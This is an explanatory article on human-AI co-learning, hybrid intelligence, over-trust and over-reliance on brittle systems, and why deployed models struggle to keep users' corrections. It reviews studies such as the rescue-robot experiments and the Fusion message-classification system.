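# Co-learning between humans and AI, and over-trust in brittle systems

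## What hybrid intelligence, co-learning and over-trust mean

Hybrid intelligence combines human and machine intelligence to reach goals that neither could reach alone, extending people's abilities instead of replacing them. A typical example is a doctor who reads scans with a diagnostic program. Many researchers who use the term also hope that the person and the program will learn from each other as they work, which they call co-learning or mutual learning. These arrangements also carry a risk of over-trust, where people believe a system is more reliable than it is in the case at hand and act on mistakes they could have caught.

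The idea grew out of an old argument about prediction. Since the psychologist Paul Meehl's work of 1954, researchers have known that even simple statistical formulas can predict better than experts, because a formula weighs the same factors in the same way every time. People keep an advantage in "broken-leg" cases, where they can see a relevant fact that the formula doesn't include. For example, a formula may predict a man's weekly visit to the cinema very well until the week he breaks his leg. *Hybrid Intelligence* (Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues, 2019) builds its concept on this difference in strengths, and lists flexibility, creativity, empathy and common sense on the human side. The boundary between human and machine strengths has moved since 2019, but the concept still holds as long as people and machines make mistakes in different cases.

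### Hybrid intelligence

Dellermann and colleagues define hybrid intelligence as the ability to reach complex goals by combining human and artificial intelligence, with better results than either could achieve alone and continuous improvement as each learns from the other. The work has to be collective, meaning that each side's actions depend on the other's, though their goals may differ, as when a person teaches a program adversarial tactics in a game. The pair also has to do better than the better of the two would alone, which researchers call complementarity. Because both sides have to keep learning, a proper test would measure how much the person and the machine have each improved as well as what they achieve together.

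Their main example is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go from the AI laboratory DeepMind. It learned from expert human moves, reached superhuman strength, and then played moves that professionals had not imagined. Zhou Ruiyang, a world champion, said that everyone was now trying styles that nobody had tried before. AlphaGo and the professionals learned from each other, but they never worked on a position together. The program learned from records of human play, and people learned later by playing against it and watching its matches.

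A companion paper, *The future of human-AI collaboration* (2021), ties the learning more closely to performance by requiring each side to get better at a certain task through its experience with the other. *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (2020) objects that this condition excludes most systems that use both human and machine intelligence, such as Teachable Machine, a tool that lets a user train a classifier by giving it examples and checking its output. On this account, the classifier learns but the user learns nothing new. One could reply that the user at least finds out which examples confuse the classifier, and definitions of mutual learning differ on whether that should count.

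*A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) leaves mutual learning out of its definition. It defines hybrid intelligence as the combination of human and machine intelligence that augments human intellect instead of replacing it and achieves goals neither could reach alone. The practical advantage is that a system can count as hybrid without mutual learning, so researchers can investigate whether mutual learning occurs.

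They break the task of building such systems into four challenges, each of which they put as a question:

- Collaborative: how can developers make AI systems that work in synergy with people? Akata and colleagues think this requires machines that can represent what their partners believe and intend.
- Adaptive: how can these systems learn from and adapt to people and their environment?
- Responsible: how can developers ensure that the systems behave ethically and responsibly?
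- Explainable: how can AI systems and people share and explain their awareness, goals and strategies?

Akata and colleagues acknowledge a conflict within the adaptive challenge. Teams, tasks and preferences change, so nobody can set a system's competence permanently before deployment. Yet a system that keeps changing is harder to keep safe, and the reasons for its past decisions are harder to trace. The question about adaptation also covers only the machine's learning, while the person's learning enters the agenda mainly through explanation.

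Definitions have multiplied since. Nguyen, in *Human-AI Shared Regulation for Hybrid Intelligence in Learning and Teaching* (2025), finds broad agreement that hybrid intelligence combines human and artificial intelligence for better results, but much less agreement on how. One view Nguyen describes is that users should still have the skills to do the task without the technology. This view comes from a worry about deskilling, which is when people lose a skill through lack of practice because a system does the work.

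### Who learns from whom

Most learning between people and machines runs one way. In human-in-the-loop learning, people train the machine, for example by marking an email as spam. Nixdorf, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reciprocal learning in human–machine collaboration*, sort the methods by who controls the process. In active learning, the system selects the cases and the expert only labels them or gives feedback. In machine teaching, the expert controls what goes into the training. In interactive machine learning, the person and the system share control, and the person corrects the system's output.

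In computer-in-the-loop learning, the machine teaches the person instead, as a language app does when it corrects a learner's pronunciation. Ordinary decision support may not teach the person anything. Dellermann and colleagues describe a doctor who makes decisions using a machine's predictions, and they expect the doctor to learn from the extra guidance. But a doctor might equally use such predictions for years and learn nothing.

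The phrase "human in the loop" can be confusing because it has another meaning in writing on oversight. Nguyen explains that in that context it describes a system that needs a person to intervene before it can reach a decision, while a human "over the loop" monitors the system and steps in only when necessary. A person can be in the loop in the oversight sense without teaching the machine anything.

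Learning in both directions combines the two one-way forms. Nixdorf and colleagues give an example from transport inside factories, in which workers tell driverless vehicles about changes to the building's layout, the vehicles map traffic and detect unplanned obstacles, and both contributions improve the routes. The example is hypothetical, and it also shows how easily an exchange of information can be mistaken for learning. Nixdorf and colleagues treat human learning as a permanent change in behaviour and machine learning as improvement in performance over time. A worker who reads on a screen that an aisle is blocked has received useful information, but she has not learned in this sense unless it permanently changes how she plans her routes.

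To learn while people use it, a model needs continual learning, the ability to keep learning after deployment without losing what it learned earlier. Some systems in the literature instead use a fixed model, which their developers adjust afterwards.

### A broad and a strict definition of mutual learning

van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, give the broad definition. Co-learning is the process in which people and AI systems that work together adapt to each other and learn over time, and what they learn may concern the task, themselves, their partner or the way to divide the work. Suppose one team member sees another struggling and interrupts its own job to help. The one who receives help may learn that it can count on this partner for that kind of problem, and on the broad definition this is co-learning even if neither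 has become any better at the job itself. Wang and Chen (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Mutual Learning*, are similarly inclusive: for them mutual learning occurs when people and AI agents preserve, exchange and improve knowledge while they collaborate.

Nixdorf and colleagues strictly define what they call reciprocal human-machine learning by four principles. The system principle requires at least one human and one machine agent. The interaction principle requires them to exchange information and give each other feedback that serves improvement. The task principle requires both to take part in the same task and at least partly share its goals. The learning principle, the strictest of the four, requires both to learn something about the task or its context that improves performance on the task. Learning about the other agent in order to communicate better does not count.

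Sorting messages into categories fits the idea of co-learning well, because a person and a model can both become better classifiers. *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* develops a theory of joint and continual learning for this case. A language tutor that adapts to a student's accent fits less well, since the student learns the language while the program learns about the student. Nixdorf and colleagues call such cases asymmetric, and they don't use the term co-learning when both sides learn only about each other. AlphaGo would also fit poorly, because opponents in a match hardly share a goal.

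Whether an experiment succeeded can depend on which definition is used. In a simulated earthquake rescue, van den Bosch and colleagues found that exercises designed to promote learning improved people's understanding of their robot partner but not the team's performance. On the human side, this counts as co-learning in the broad sense but not in the strict sense, which requires the team to perform better.

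A strict definition keeps mere familiarity with a machine from counting as progress. But learning about a partner can also improve the work. If a radiologist discovers that a program misreads scans from one particular scanner, she has learned something about her partner that will prevent wrong diagnoses. This is the kind of knowledge people most need to avoid over-trusting a system, and the broad definition clearly includes it.

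### Trust, reliance and brittleness

The radiologist has improved her mental model, which is a person's working idea of what a system can do, how it behaves and when it fails. A commuter has a mental model of her navigation app if she knows that it handles traffic jams well but doesn't account for the Saturday street market. In *Six Challenges for Human-AI Co-learning*, van den Bosch, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2019) argue that machines need mental models too, with information about the context of the task and their own role in it.

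No user's mental model is complete. In *Trust in Automation*, a review on which much of this field still draws, Lee and See (2004) argue that trust guides reliance when complexity and unexpected situations make it impractical to understand the automation fully. Users can therefore trust automation too much or too little. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, apply this to automated driving, where too much trust endangers the driver and others on the road, and too little leaves the driver steering when the automation could drive more safely.

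Over-trust is an attitude, whereas over-reliance is the behaviour of accepting a system's output when it is wrong. A driver who believes that his car's lane-keeping system can follow a road under snow over-trusts it, even if he keeps his hands on the wheel. A writer who accepts a spelling checker's wrong correction over-relies on it. The two usually occur together, but people can over-rely on a system they don't trust. An exhausted clerk, for example, may doubt a program's wrong figures but pass them on because she has no time to check. Under-reliance is rejecting an output that is right, as when a driver ignores a correct warning of a closed road. Lee and See used the older terms "misuse" for inappropriate reliance on automation and "disuse" for rejecting its capabilities.

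Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. A pharmacist shows it if she used to check every prescription for dangerous combinations but now checks only when the software raises an alert. The habit does no harm when the software is right, which is partly why it forms. The term also appears in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely automatically or too heavily on the output. Awareness is a modest demand, and the text does not distinguish the habit from the error it may cause.

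Over-trust matters largely because systems may be brittle, meaning that they perform well on familiar cases but fail sharply and without warning on unfamiliar ones. A plant-identification app is brittle if it names every flower in the garden correctly, then gives a plastic rose a species name with no indication of uncertainty. Meehl's formula, which fails in the week of the broken leg, is also brittle. Akata and colleagues warned in 2020 that when a system matches experts in a narrow field, users would overestimate its range and deploy it for tasks at which it is not competent. Evidence is needed to judge how well that describes more recent and more general systems.

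A system could partly protect its users by signalling doubt, if the signal is accurate. Calibration is the match between stated or felt confidence and how often the answer is right. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. But good calibration on average does not guarantee good calibration in unusual cases. The forecaster could be badly overconfident about rare storms without much effect on her yearly record.

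### Measuring reliance

Dellermann and colleagues say that designers should aim for a balance between trust and distrust, and not for as much trust as possible. To tell whether people have found the balance, a researcher has to count two kinds of error separately. Take a system that is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a person who sees each answer and accepts or rejects it:

| | System right (80 cases) | System wrong (20 cases) |
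|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 76 | 14 |
| Person rejects | 4 | 6 |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that the person accepts, here 14 out of 20, or 70%. Under-reliance is the share of right answers that she rejects, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. The overall acceptance rate obscures how many errors she accepts, because accepting 90 answers from a system that is right 80 times looks like only slight overconfidence.

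If each question has only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, so the pair is right in 76 + 6 = 82 cases, two more than the system alone. This is complementarity only if the person alone would have been right in fewer than 82. With perfect reliance, the pair would have been right in all 100 cases. Of the 18 it got wrong, 14 were due to over-reliance.

These figures are imperfect measures of reliance, because a person who accepts the system's answer may have reached it independently. Lee and See also point out that reliance is often a matter of degree, while the table includes only acceptance or rejection. The rate of over-reliance depends only on the cases where the system is wrong, so it is uncertain when there are few of them. If the system is wrong in two of 100 cases, the rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

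The two rates are also connected. Someone who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and accepts 90% of them all will, on average, accept 90% of the wrong answers and reject 10% of the right ones. If she grows suspicious and accepts only half, both rates become 50%. The rates always add up to 100%, so being more cautious reduces one error only by increasing the other. The person in the table does better, with a sum of 75%, because she can sometimes tell which answers are wrong.

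Mutual learning and over-trust belong to one subject because a person has to learn where a system fails before they can trust it selectively. Until then, they can only trust or distrust it entirely.

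## The view that mutual learning has to be designed

People can use a system for a long time without learning where it fails. Two research groups conclude from this that designers have to plan for learning on both sides. One group, at TNO (the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research) and Delft University of Technology, studies teams of a person and a robot. The other, information systems researcher Dov Te'eni and his colleagues, builds software in which experts and a model both learn to classify messages. Both groups build set points into the work where one partner explains something, gives the other an instruction or feedback, or stops to reflect.

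### Why use alone may not be enough

The Dutch group's argument starts from how people see machines. *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning* (Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people worked with a simulated rescue robot. According to van den Bosch and colleagues, who followed up this experiment in 2025, the participants tended to treat the robot as a tool and did not realise that learning activities would help the team. Someone who sees a system as a tool has little reason to explain anything to it or to ask what information it lacks.

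Experience can also teach people the wrong thing. In the 2025 experiment, participants constantly made up explanations for what the robot did. One saw it walk through mud, which slowed it down, and concluded that the rules allowed robots but not people to cross mud. Another saw no need to tell the robot about mud because they assumed it would avoid mud anyway. Both were wrong, but neither had a reason to doubt their idea. People who learn only by watching a system can form a mental model that makes sense to them but is false, which is one way they can come to over-trust the system.

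Another reason to design for mutual learning is that few AI systems are meant to teach. In *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments*, Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues (2026) argue that developers of AI for highly skilled work aim for good predictions and decisions, and almost never try to help the user learn. They compare such a system to a teacher who only tells students the answers to difficult mathematics problems. Its users learn only by accident, if at all, and may lose skill.

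van den Bosch and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of learning. Emergent learning comes from chance events during shared work, as when a robot moves back and forth in front of a jammed door and its partner works out that it needs help. Intentional learning happens in situations that somebody has designed for the purpose. If the robot also sends a message that it cannot open the door alone, its partner no longer has to guess.

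The group calls its reusable plans for such situations learning design patterns. In software design, a pattern is a standard solution, such as a drop-down menu, to a recurring problem. A learning design pattern specifies which partner should do what in which situation so that someone's mental model improves.

The task has to suit this kind of learning too. The partners must depend on each other, either because one cannot do part of the job alone (a hard dependency) or because help makes the job faster (a soft one). They need several chances to learn, since they generally miss the first. The workload also has to stay moderate, because overloaded people concentrate on their own task and stop watching their partner. This seriously limits learning in control rooms and emergency wards, where unusual cases often come at the busiest times.

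Designers also have to meet requirements for the machine. In their 2019 paper, van den Bosch and colleagues identify six challenges for people and machines working together in an adaptive, dynamic and personalised way. The principles behind these challenges require a machine to have mental models of the task, its own role and its partners' roles (the last is called a "theory of mind"). They also require it to have a way to express and clarify its internal states to its partners.

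*Reciprocal Human Machine Learning (RHML)*, a position paper from Te'eni's group, instead bases its approach on how people learn in pairs. It draws on Ton Jörg's theory of reciprocal learning and on Havruta, the Jewish tradition in which two partners read a text together and challenge each other's interpretations. Under this approach, an expert and a model should repeatedly respond to each other's judgements so that both can revise them.

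People sometimes learn from machines when nobody has planned for it, as Go professionals did when they learned new styles from AlphaGo. But those players were highly motivated, they could study every move afterwards, and each game had a clear result. A doctor or a grid operator may wait months to find out whether a decision was right, or never find out. The case for designed learning is therefore stronger where feedback is slow or ambiguous.

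### How rare mutual learning is

Designers would have less reason to plan for mutual learning if it arose easily on its own. Two literature reviews seem to disagree about how common it is.

*Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews work published before January 2024. The researchers searched three databases for terms such as "co-learning", "co-adaptation" and "mutual adaptation". They found 373 records, removed 131 duplicates and selected 92 papers to read in full. They describe about 84% of the studies as two-way, 6% as one-way and 5% as both, with no information for the rest. This might suggest mutual learning is the normal case.

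However, the share is high largely because Kumar and colleagues chose studies mainly for involving two-way learning, adaptation and evolution, and kept a few one-way studies for comparison. Their percentages also fit a total of 82 papers (69 of 82 is 84.1%), but their table has 77. They also use the label "two-way" loosely, applying it to a conversational program that estimates its user's mental state and adapts to it. The table lists a sample of one person for that study and describes only the program's adaptation.

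Nixdorf and colleagues started from a strict definition, under which both sides must get better at the shared task. Their search in December 2024 was much broader than that definition and returned 118,543 hits. Limits on date, language and type of publication removed most of these, and a filter for papers that mention humans often enough left 6,322. The reviewers checked the abstracts against six criteria, kept 56 papers and found 16 more by following citations. Of these 72 papers, 35 mainly develop concepts and 37 present use cases or illustrative examples.

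Even these 72 papers do not all meet the strict definition, because the selection criteria required both the person and the machine to learn, but not necessarily about the task. Nixdorf and colleagues therefore sorted the papers by what each side was supposed to learn. In some, both sides learn about the task, while in the others the learning is asymmetric or concerns only the partners themselves and their interaction.

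From the use cases they derived four typical designs:

- Crowd-based: several people propose solutions to the same problem, and a machine merges these and returns the result to the group. Maintenance workers could use this for a fault that has no standard repair procedure.
- Contradictory: a person and a machine do the same task separately, and their disagreements prompt both to reconsider. This could suit the visual inspection of manufactured parts.
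- Exploitative: whichever partner is more expert teaches the other. For example, experienced technicians could build up a record of successful repairs from which the system later teaches new staff.
- Collaborative: the partners work in parallel, change who does what as needed, and learn by watching each other. The rescue robot belongs here.

The review describes the studies' aims and designs but does not count how many measured learning on both sides. Nixdorf and colleagues list the 2022 rescue experiment among studies that combined supervised machine learning with pre-trained models, but a person secretly controlled its robot. So although the experiment was designed for learning in both directions, it could not show how well a machine learns from its partner.

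The reviewers also found several of the systems technically immature. Some used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, but needed more repetitions than anyone could provide in a reasonable time. None of the papers focused on teaching people to evaluate, one of the more demanding levels in the scheme of educational goals the reviewers used. People need to evaluate a system's output to notice when it is wrong.

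The two reviews got different results because they drew on different collections of papers and addressed different questions. Kumar and colleagues searched papers that already used the vocabulary of mutual adaptation. Nixdorf and colleagues searched a vast collection that included almost any paper on humans, machines, interaction and training. Neither 84% nor 72 out of 118,543 measures how often mutual learning happens in ordinary use. To find out, researchers would have to sample systems that people use every day and test whether both the users and the models improve.

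Both reviews include a business example, an air cargo system by Döppner, Derckx and Schoder. A model trained on earlier solutions gives workers recommendations, and its developers can later add the workers' own solutions to the training data. The workers and the model can therefore learn from each other, but finding out whether the workers become better planners requires testing them.

### Two experiments with a rescue robot

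Schoonderwoerd and colleagues tested two learning design patterns in their 2022 experiment. According to *Human-AI Co-Learning*, TNO's summary of the results, the 35 participants played a search-and-rescue computer game in which only the person could treat victims and only the robot could clear rubble from a building's entrance. A TNO employee controlled the robot behind the scenes, following a model of what an AI system would do.

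Everyone played twice, and the robot's behaviour in the first round was less than ideal by design. Between the rounds, the experimental group used two interfaces. The first showed a report of the robot's actions, with the information it had and its goal at each point. The second let participants write a new rule for the robot, and the robot then explained how the rule would change its behaviour. The control group used neither interface.

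People in the experimental group learned where the robot's knowledge was wrong or missing and how to correct it. They also paid more attention to the robot in the second round and described its behaviour more accurately. But Schoonderwoerd and colleagues found no effect on how smoothly the person and robot worked together or on team performance.

In the 2025 experiment, the learning happened within the game, and a program replaced the hidden employee. In the game, an earthquake has struck a village, and a participant and a robot have to bring all the victims to a command post. The designers gave each partner only some of the information needed. Participants knew that mud slows movement and that both partners are needed to carry a severely wounded victim. The robot's program included the information that both partners have to remove a jammed door together and that standing in a doorway protects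 them from further earthquakes.

van den Bosch and colleagues randomly divided 45 people into two groups. One learned by experience, with only the robot's behaviour to go on. Shortly before an earthquake, for example, the robot walked to a doorway and stood there. The other group also received prompts if they did not react, in a fixed order:

1. Explain: the robot sent a message that it was taking shelter from an upcoming earthquake.
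2. Assign: the robot asked the participant to walk to the nearest doorway.
3. Reflect: headquarters asked the participant why the robot was standing in the doorway.

The prompts stopped once the participant showed signs of having learned. To teach the robot, people who learned by experience could only stand next to a severely wounded victim and wait for it to notice. People in the prompted group could also choose a message that explained the problem or asked for help.

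The robot's programmers had decided in advance what would count as teaching and how its behaviour would then change, so it did not learn in the usual machine-learning sense. After one joint rescue, for instance, it would come to help whenever the participant paused beside another severely wounded victim. Van den Bosch and colleagues call this a first step and leave the AI's own learning for future work, so the experiment tests only the human side of co-learning.

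After an instruction video and two training sessions, participants played a session with all four problems and then answered questions. The paper's text and tables give some counts differently. These are the figures from the tables:

| What participants knew or noticed | Prompted learning | Learning by experience |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed that mud slowed the robot | 15 of 23 | 7 of 22 |
| Knew how to tell that an earthquake was coming | 18 of 23 | 8 of 22 |
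| Knew where the robot would then stand | 23 of 23 | 12 of 22 |
| Knew where to take shelter themselves | 20 of 23 | 9 of 22 |
| Expected the robot to cross mud at the start | 13 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Noticed that the robot at first lacked the rule about carrying victims together | 14 of 23 | 14 of 22 |

The first four differences are statistically significant and the last two are not. The prompts helped most with earthquakes, where the robot had information that people lacked, and less with gaps in the robot's knowledge. Almost everyone learned to remove jammed doors, so results on that problem could not distinguish the groups.

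Some of the better answers may only reflect what participants had read in the messages. In one possible message, headquarters asked why the robot was walking slowly, which almost gives away the answer about mud. But none of the messages mentioned the red cross that appeared on the participant's figure if it was not in a doorway when an earthquake struck. Reading them therefore doesn't as easily explain why 11 of 20 people in the prompted group worked out when the cross appeared, compared with 3 of 22 in the other group.

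Many of those who learned by experience thought the robot in the doorway was doing nothing. Eleven of them took the shaking screen as their warning, but by then the earthquake had begun.

The prompted group also reported a higher mental load, averaging 9.74 on a scale up to 20, against 6.64 in the other group. The groups did not differ in how much they trusted the robot, how smoothly they thought the work had gone or how much they felt like a team. Most participants filled in the questionnaire on trust and teamwork very quickly and avoided its extreme answers, so it may have missed real differences. Still, the results show no sign that a better mental model changed trust.

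Team performance did not clearly improve. The only significant difference was that prompted participants failed to shelter from earthquakes 8.5 times on average, against 11.1 for the others. They also stepped in mud less often (18.2 times against 24), as did their robots (1.2 against 4), but chance could explain both results. The researchers could not compare how many victims teams saved, because every team that finished the mission had saved them all.

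### A learning cycle in Fusion

Te'eni's group has tried to get experts and a real model to learn from each other. Its system, Fusion, helps experts classify messages from online forums about drug trafficking and hacker attacks. People can't read all the messages, and a model alone may miss the context that gives a message its meaning. For example, it may classify a drug dealer's code word as harmless.

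The work starts with people. Silverman, Te'eni and colleagues, in *A hybrid mixed methods design of qualitative enhancement and reciprocal feedback loop*, place a qualitative phase before the automatic classification, and a reciprocal phase alongside it. Once the experts have a first idea of the categories, a learning cycle goes roughly as follows:

1. The model classifies a set of messages and shows the results to an expert, with feedback and explanations.
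2. The expert compares these with her own judgement. If the model has put a harmless message in the drug category, she can look for the words that misled it.
3. She revises her own idea of the category. She may find that a keyword she relied on is too broad, or that the model has found a term she didn't know.
4. She gives the model feedback, such as corrected categories or a better set of keywords.
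5. The developers' learning method updates the model with this feedback, and the next cycle begins.

Nixdorf and colleagues class Fusion among the systems with a pre-trained model, which improves between rounds of work and not during them.

*The Design of Reciprocal Learning between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Zagalsky, Te'Eni and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the system in two case studies. The experts improved the model's classification over time, and both the experts and the model learned more about how to classify the messages. *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* adds two experiments that tracked how the humans and the machine learned over eight cycles. This work is much closer to the strict definition than the rescue game is, because both sides work on one task and the researchers study how each learns.

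The model's gain is easier to verify than the expert's, because researchers can test the model on messages with known categories. An expert's concept of a category may become more detailed without becoming more accurate, so the best evidence of her learning would be a test in which she classifies new messages without the model. It would also help to compare her with an expert who had read the same messages without Fusion, because some of her gain might have come from practice alone.

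In classification, the expert and the model also produce the same kind of answer, so each can learn by comparing its answer with the other's. A robot and a rescue worker do different jobs, so neither can simply correct its own output by looking at the other's. Bar-Ilan University lists later work by the group on influential jihadist preachers on the darknet (2024) and on intelligence about cyber threats (2025). Both again involve finding patterns in what people write online.

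### Why better understanding brought so little

The two rescue experiments are a problem for the view, because they supported understanding but did not show clearly better teamwork. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that the training was too short. They interpret the higher mental load as a sign that people were learning, and argue that this kind of effort often improves performance only later. This is possible, but reading and answering extra messages would raise mental load even if nobody learned anything. A longer experiment could test these explanations by removing the prompts after a while and checking whether load falls and performance rises.

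The task was probably also too easy for its results to be very informative. Participants found it fairly simple and felt little time pressure. The instructions warned that the victims' condition would get worse, but the simulation did not include this, so no victims died because a rescue was slow. Failing to shelter only slowed a player down temporarily. Even a perfect understanding of earthquakes would therefore have helped a team little.

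The experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate benefit, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that the prompts had no effect. The two groups' averages for steps in mud differ by 5.8, or about 0.38 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). If the true effect were that large, an experiment with 45 people would produce a significant result only about one time in four. Detecting it four times out of five would take around 110 people in each group.

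The scripted partner is another possible reason. Almost everyone in both groups paused next to a severely wounded victim, which was enough to trigger the robot's programmed change. The robot responded no better to a participant who understood why it needed help than to one who was merely waiting. In a real co-learning system, good teaching should produce a better partner and so help the team, but the experiment largely left out this source of improvement.

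The theory may overestimate how much people need to understand their partner. Someone who copies the robot and stands in a doorway is as safe as someone who knows why the robot went there. For routine work, copying may be enough, and explanations may only add effort.

Understanding the robot's behaviour should matter more when the robot fails. Suppose it stops detecting earthquakes. A person who knows what its behaviour means, and has also learned that it can miss an earthquake, might look for other signs, while a person who only copies it will stay in the open. In the 2025 experiment, the programmers made the robot take shelter before every earthquake, so the experiment could not show whether learning design patterns reduce over-reliance, the benefit that would matter most for over-trust.

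Each of these explanations may be partly right, but the easy task and the small sample have the clearest support in the 2025 study itself. The results are enough to reject the idea that better understanding quickly and automatically improves teamwork, as van den Bosch and colleagues accept, but they don't show that it never does.

The experiments also raise the concern that the Dutch group's aims could encourage over-trust. Van den Bosch and colleagues want people to regard an AI system as a genuine teammate, with self-awareness and mental models like a person's, because people may otherwise reject it. They report that participants in their 2025 study interacted more with the robot and felt more shared commitment than participants in their earlier studies. But the robot had no sense of self, and a person who believes it does may also expect it to have other abilities it lacks. Designers who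 encourage people to see a machine as a teammate should check whether this leads people to over-trust it. Fusion seems to depend less on this belief, since an expert can learn from a model's classifications while regarding the model as a tool.

### Plans for power grids, railways and air traffic

AI4REALNET, a research project with European Union and Swiss funding, aims to bring designed learning into control rooms. It develops AI for the people who run electricity grids, railways and air traffic, where mistakes can do far more harm than in a game. Hamouche and colleagues describe how such systems could support human learning. They start from the premise that operators normally don't understand an AI system's suggestions for complex problems and don't engage with the explanations.

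They propose four ways to support an operator beyond recommending an action:

- Transparency: the system provides information about the network, for example by marking places where a bottleneck is forming.
- Exploration: the operator can try out different options in a simulation.
- Animation: the system prompts her to think, for instance with a question or a report of something unusual.
- Mirroring: the system shows her patterns in her own behaviour, such as which parts of the screen she looked at or whether her forecasts are usually too optimistic.

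Hamouche and colleagues apply these to four skills: noticing important signals, understanding what they mean, predicting what will happen next, and deciding what to do. For each skill, they follow educational theorist David Kolb's cycle of learning from experience, in which the learner has an experience, reflects on it, draws a general lesson and then tests it.

For example, a system could help a railway operator learn to predict delays. It first shows her several ways the current traffic could develop, and she makes her own forecast. Afterwards, it compares her forecast with what happened and prompts her to identify the cues she relied on. To help her find a general rule, it ranks the cues that best predict a bottleneck in the next ten minutes and maps how delays usually spread. She can then test her new strategy in a simulation without affecting real trains.

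This plan avoids one weakness of ordinary decision support, because the operator has to make her own prediction and can see where it went wrong. It may also suit control-room workloads, since she can leave the reflection and simulation for quiet periods. But some of the proposed functions run during live work, and the rescue experiment suggests that learning prompts can increase mental load. Operators may also object to a system that records where they look and compares them with their colleagues.

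The paper offers a design method and examples but no results yet. Hamouche and colleagues plan to develop concrete systems and evaluate them in later studies. They deal only with the human side of co-learning, so their method would not show whether the AI learns anything from the operators. To show that the operators learn, the evaluation would have to test whether they also predict and decide better with the system switched off, because any improvement while it is on might be due entirely to the system.

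## The view that deployed models do not keep learning

Some writers and researchers think the main obstacle to mutual learning is that deployed AI systems don't keep what users teach them. When a user corrects such a system, the correction rarely changes what it does for that user a month later. In the 2025 rescue game, programmers had written the robot's improvements in advance, and Fusion's model improves only between rounds of work.

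Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel popularized this argument. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes spending perhaps a hundred hours building small tools that use language models to tidy transcripts and pick clips. He rates the models five out of ten at these tasks, but he is more bothered that, unlike his human editors, they don't improve with practice. He compares using them to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away, writing down what went wrong, and having the next student try to play from that description.

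This is one person's experience with the models of mid-2025, but AI researchers have made similar arguments. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more hopeful. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write that deployed AI models "learn essentially nothing". If a model doesn't suit its surroundings, human experts have to rebuild it with new data. They argue that a bigger training set can't solve this, because real life keeps changing and always includes cases that the data lacks.

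If this view is right, brittleness is harder to fix than it looks. A system will repeat a mistake even after a user has found exactly where it fails and explained the mistake clearly.

### Four ways a system can keep a correction

Suppose an accountant uses an AI assistant to book invoices. Her firm has an unusual rule: it charges van repairs to the customer project that the van was serving, and uses the general vehicle account only if the van was idle. The assistant books a new clutch to the vehicle account, and she explains the rule. Her correction could change the system through four channels:

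| Channel | Who teaches | What persists | Does the correction generalise? | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The user | Nothing once the conversation ends | Often, to similar cases in the same conversation | Seconds |
| Stored memory | The user, through software that writes notes | A note outside the model | Only if the software finds the note and the model applies it | Usually by the next conversation |
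| Weight updates | The user, or whoever selects the training examples | Changes inside the model | Possibly widely, including to cases where it is wrong | Overnight in some experiments |
| Next release | The provider, using data from many users | A new model for everyone | Common practices do, but one firm's exception probably doesn't | Weeks to months |

In the current conversation, her explanation becomes part of the model's context, the text it can draw on for its next answer. If she then uploads an invoice for a windscreen, the assistant may well charge it to the right project. Patel noticed the same thing when he wrote essays with a model. Its early suggestions were bad, but they improved after he rewrote a paragraph and told it what he had done.

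Goedecke, in *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, compares context to short-term working memory. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay the same, so a new conversation starts without the rule. An assistant can also lose the rule during a single long conversation, because some assistants replace older text with a summary. Patel found that the coding assistant Claude Code often undid an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

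Stored memory carries information from one conversation to the next. The software writes a note such as "charge van repairs to the customer project", searches its notes when a new invoice arrives, and adds any matches to the context. *AMemGym* (2026), a test of assistants' memory, separates failures of writing, reading and use. The note above shows a writing failure because it leaves out idle vans. A reading failure occurs if the search doesn't match an invoice for a windscreen to the note about van repairs. A use failure occurs if the model has the right note in its context but still books the invoice to the vehicle account.

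In a weight update, a developer or an automatic process turns the correction into training examples and adjusts the model itself. The assistant could then apply the rule without a note. But a single correction is very little to train on, so the model might learn the rule too broadly and start charging printer repairs to customer projects. Baseten (2026), a company that sells AI infrastructure, points out that an employee may hear an instruction once and have to follow it forever.

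The correction might also reach the provider, who could use it with other people's conversations to train the next release. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes providers updating deployed models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each interaction. Most firms don't record van repairs this way, so a model trained on the pooled data would probably learn the usual treatment. That treatment is right for other firms, but the accountant would have to explain her rule again.

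Providers also use releases to add skills that many customers need. In a second essay that December, Patel (2025) noted that AI laboratories were training models in advance to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if models could soon learn such things on the job. Training in advance can't cover a rule that only one firm uses, so the accountant has to rely on memory or on weight updates made for her firm alone.

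### How new training erases old skills

Changing the weights seems closest to what people do when they learn, but it can destroy what the model already knew. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. If a developer trained the assistant only on van repairs, it would happen like this:

1. The model starts with weights that work for many tasks, and most of these weights affect several tasks at once.
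2. The developer gives it the new examples. A formula called the loss measures how far its answers are from the right ones.
3. The training program calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and makes those changes.
4. The examples include no ordinary invoices, so the loss stays low even if the model gets worse at booking them.
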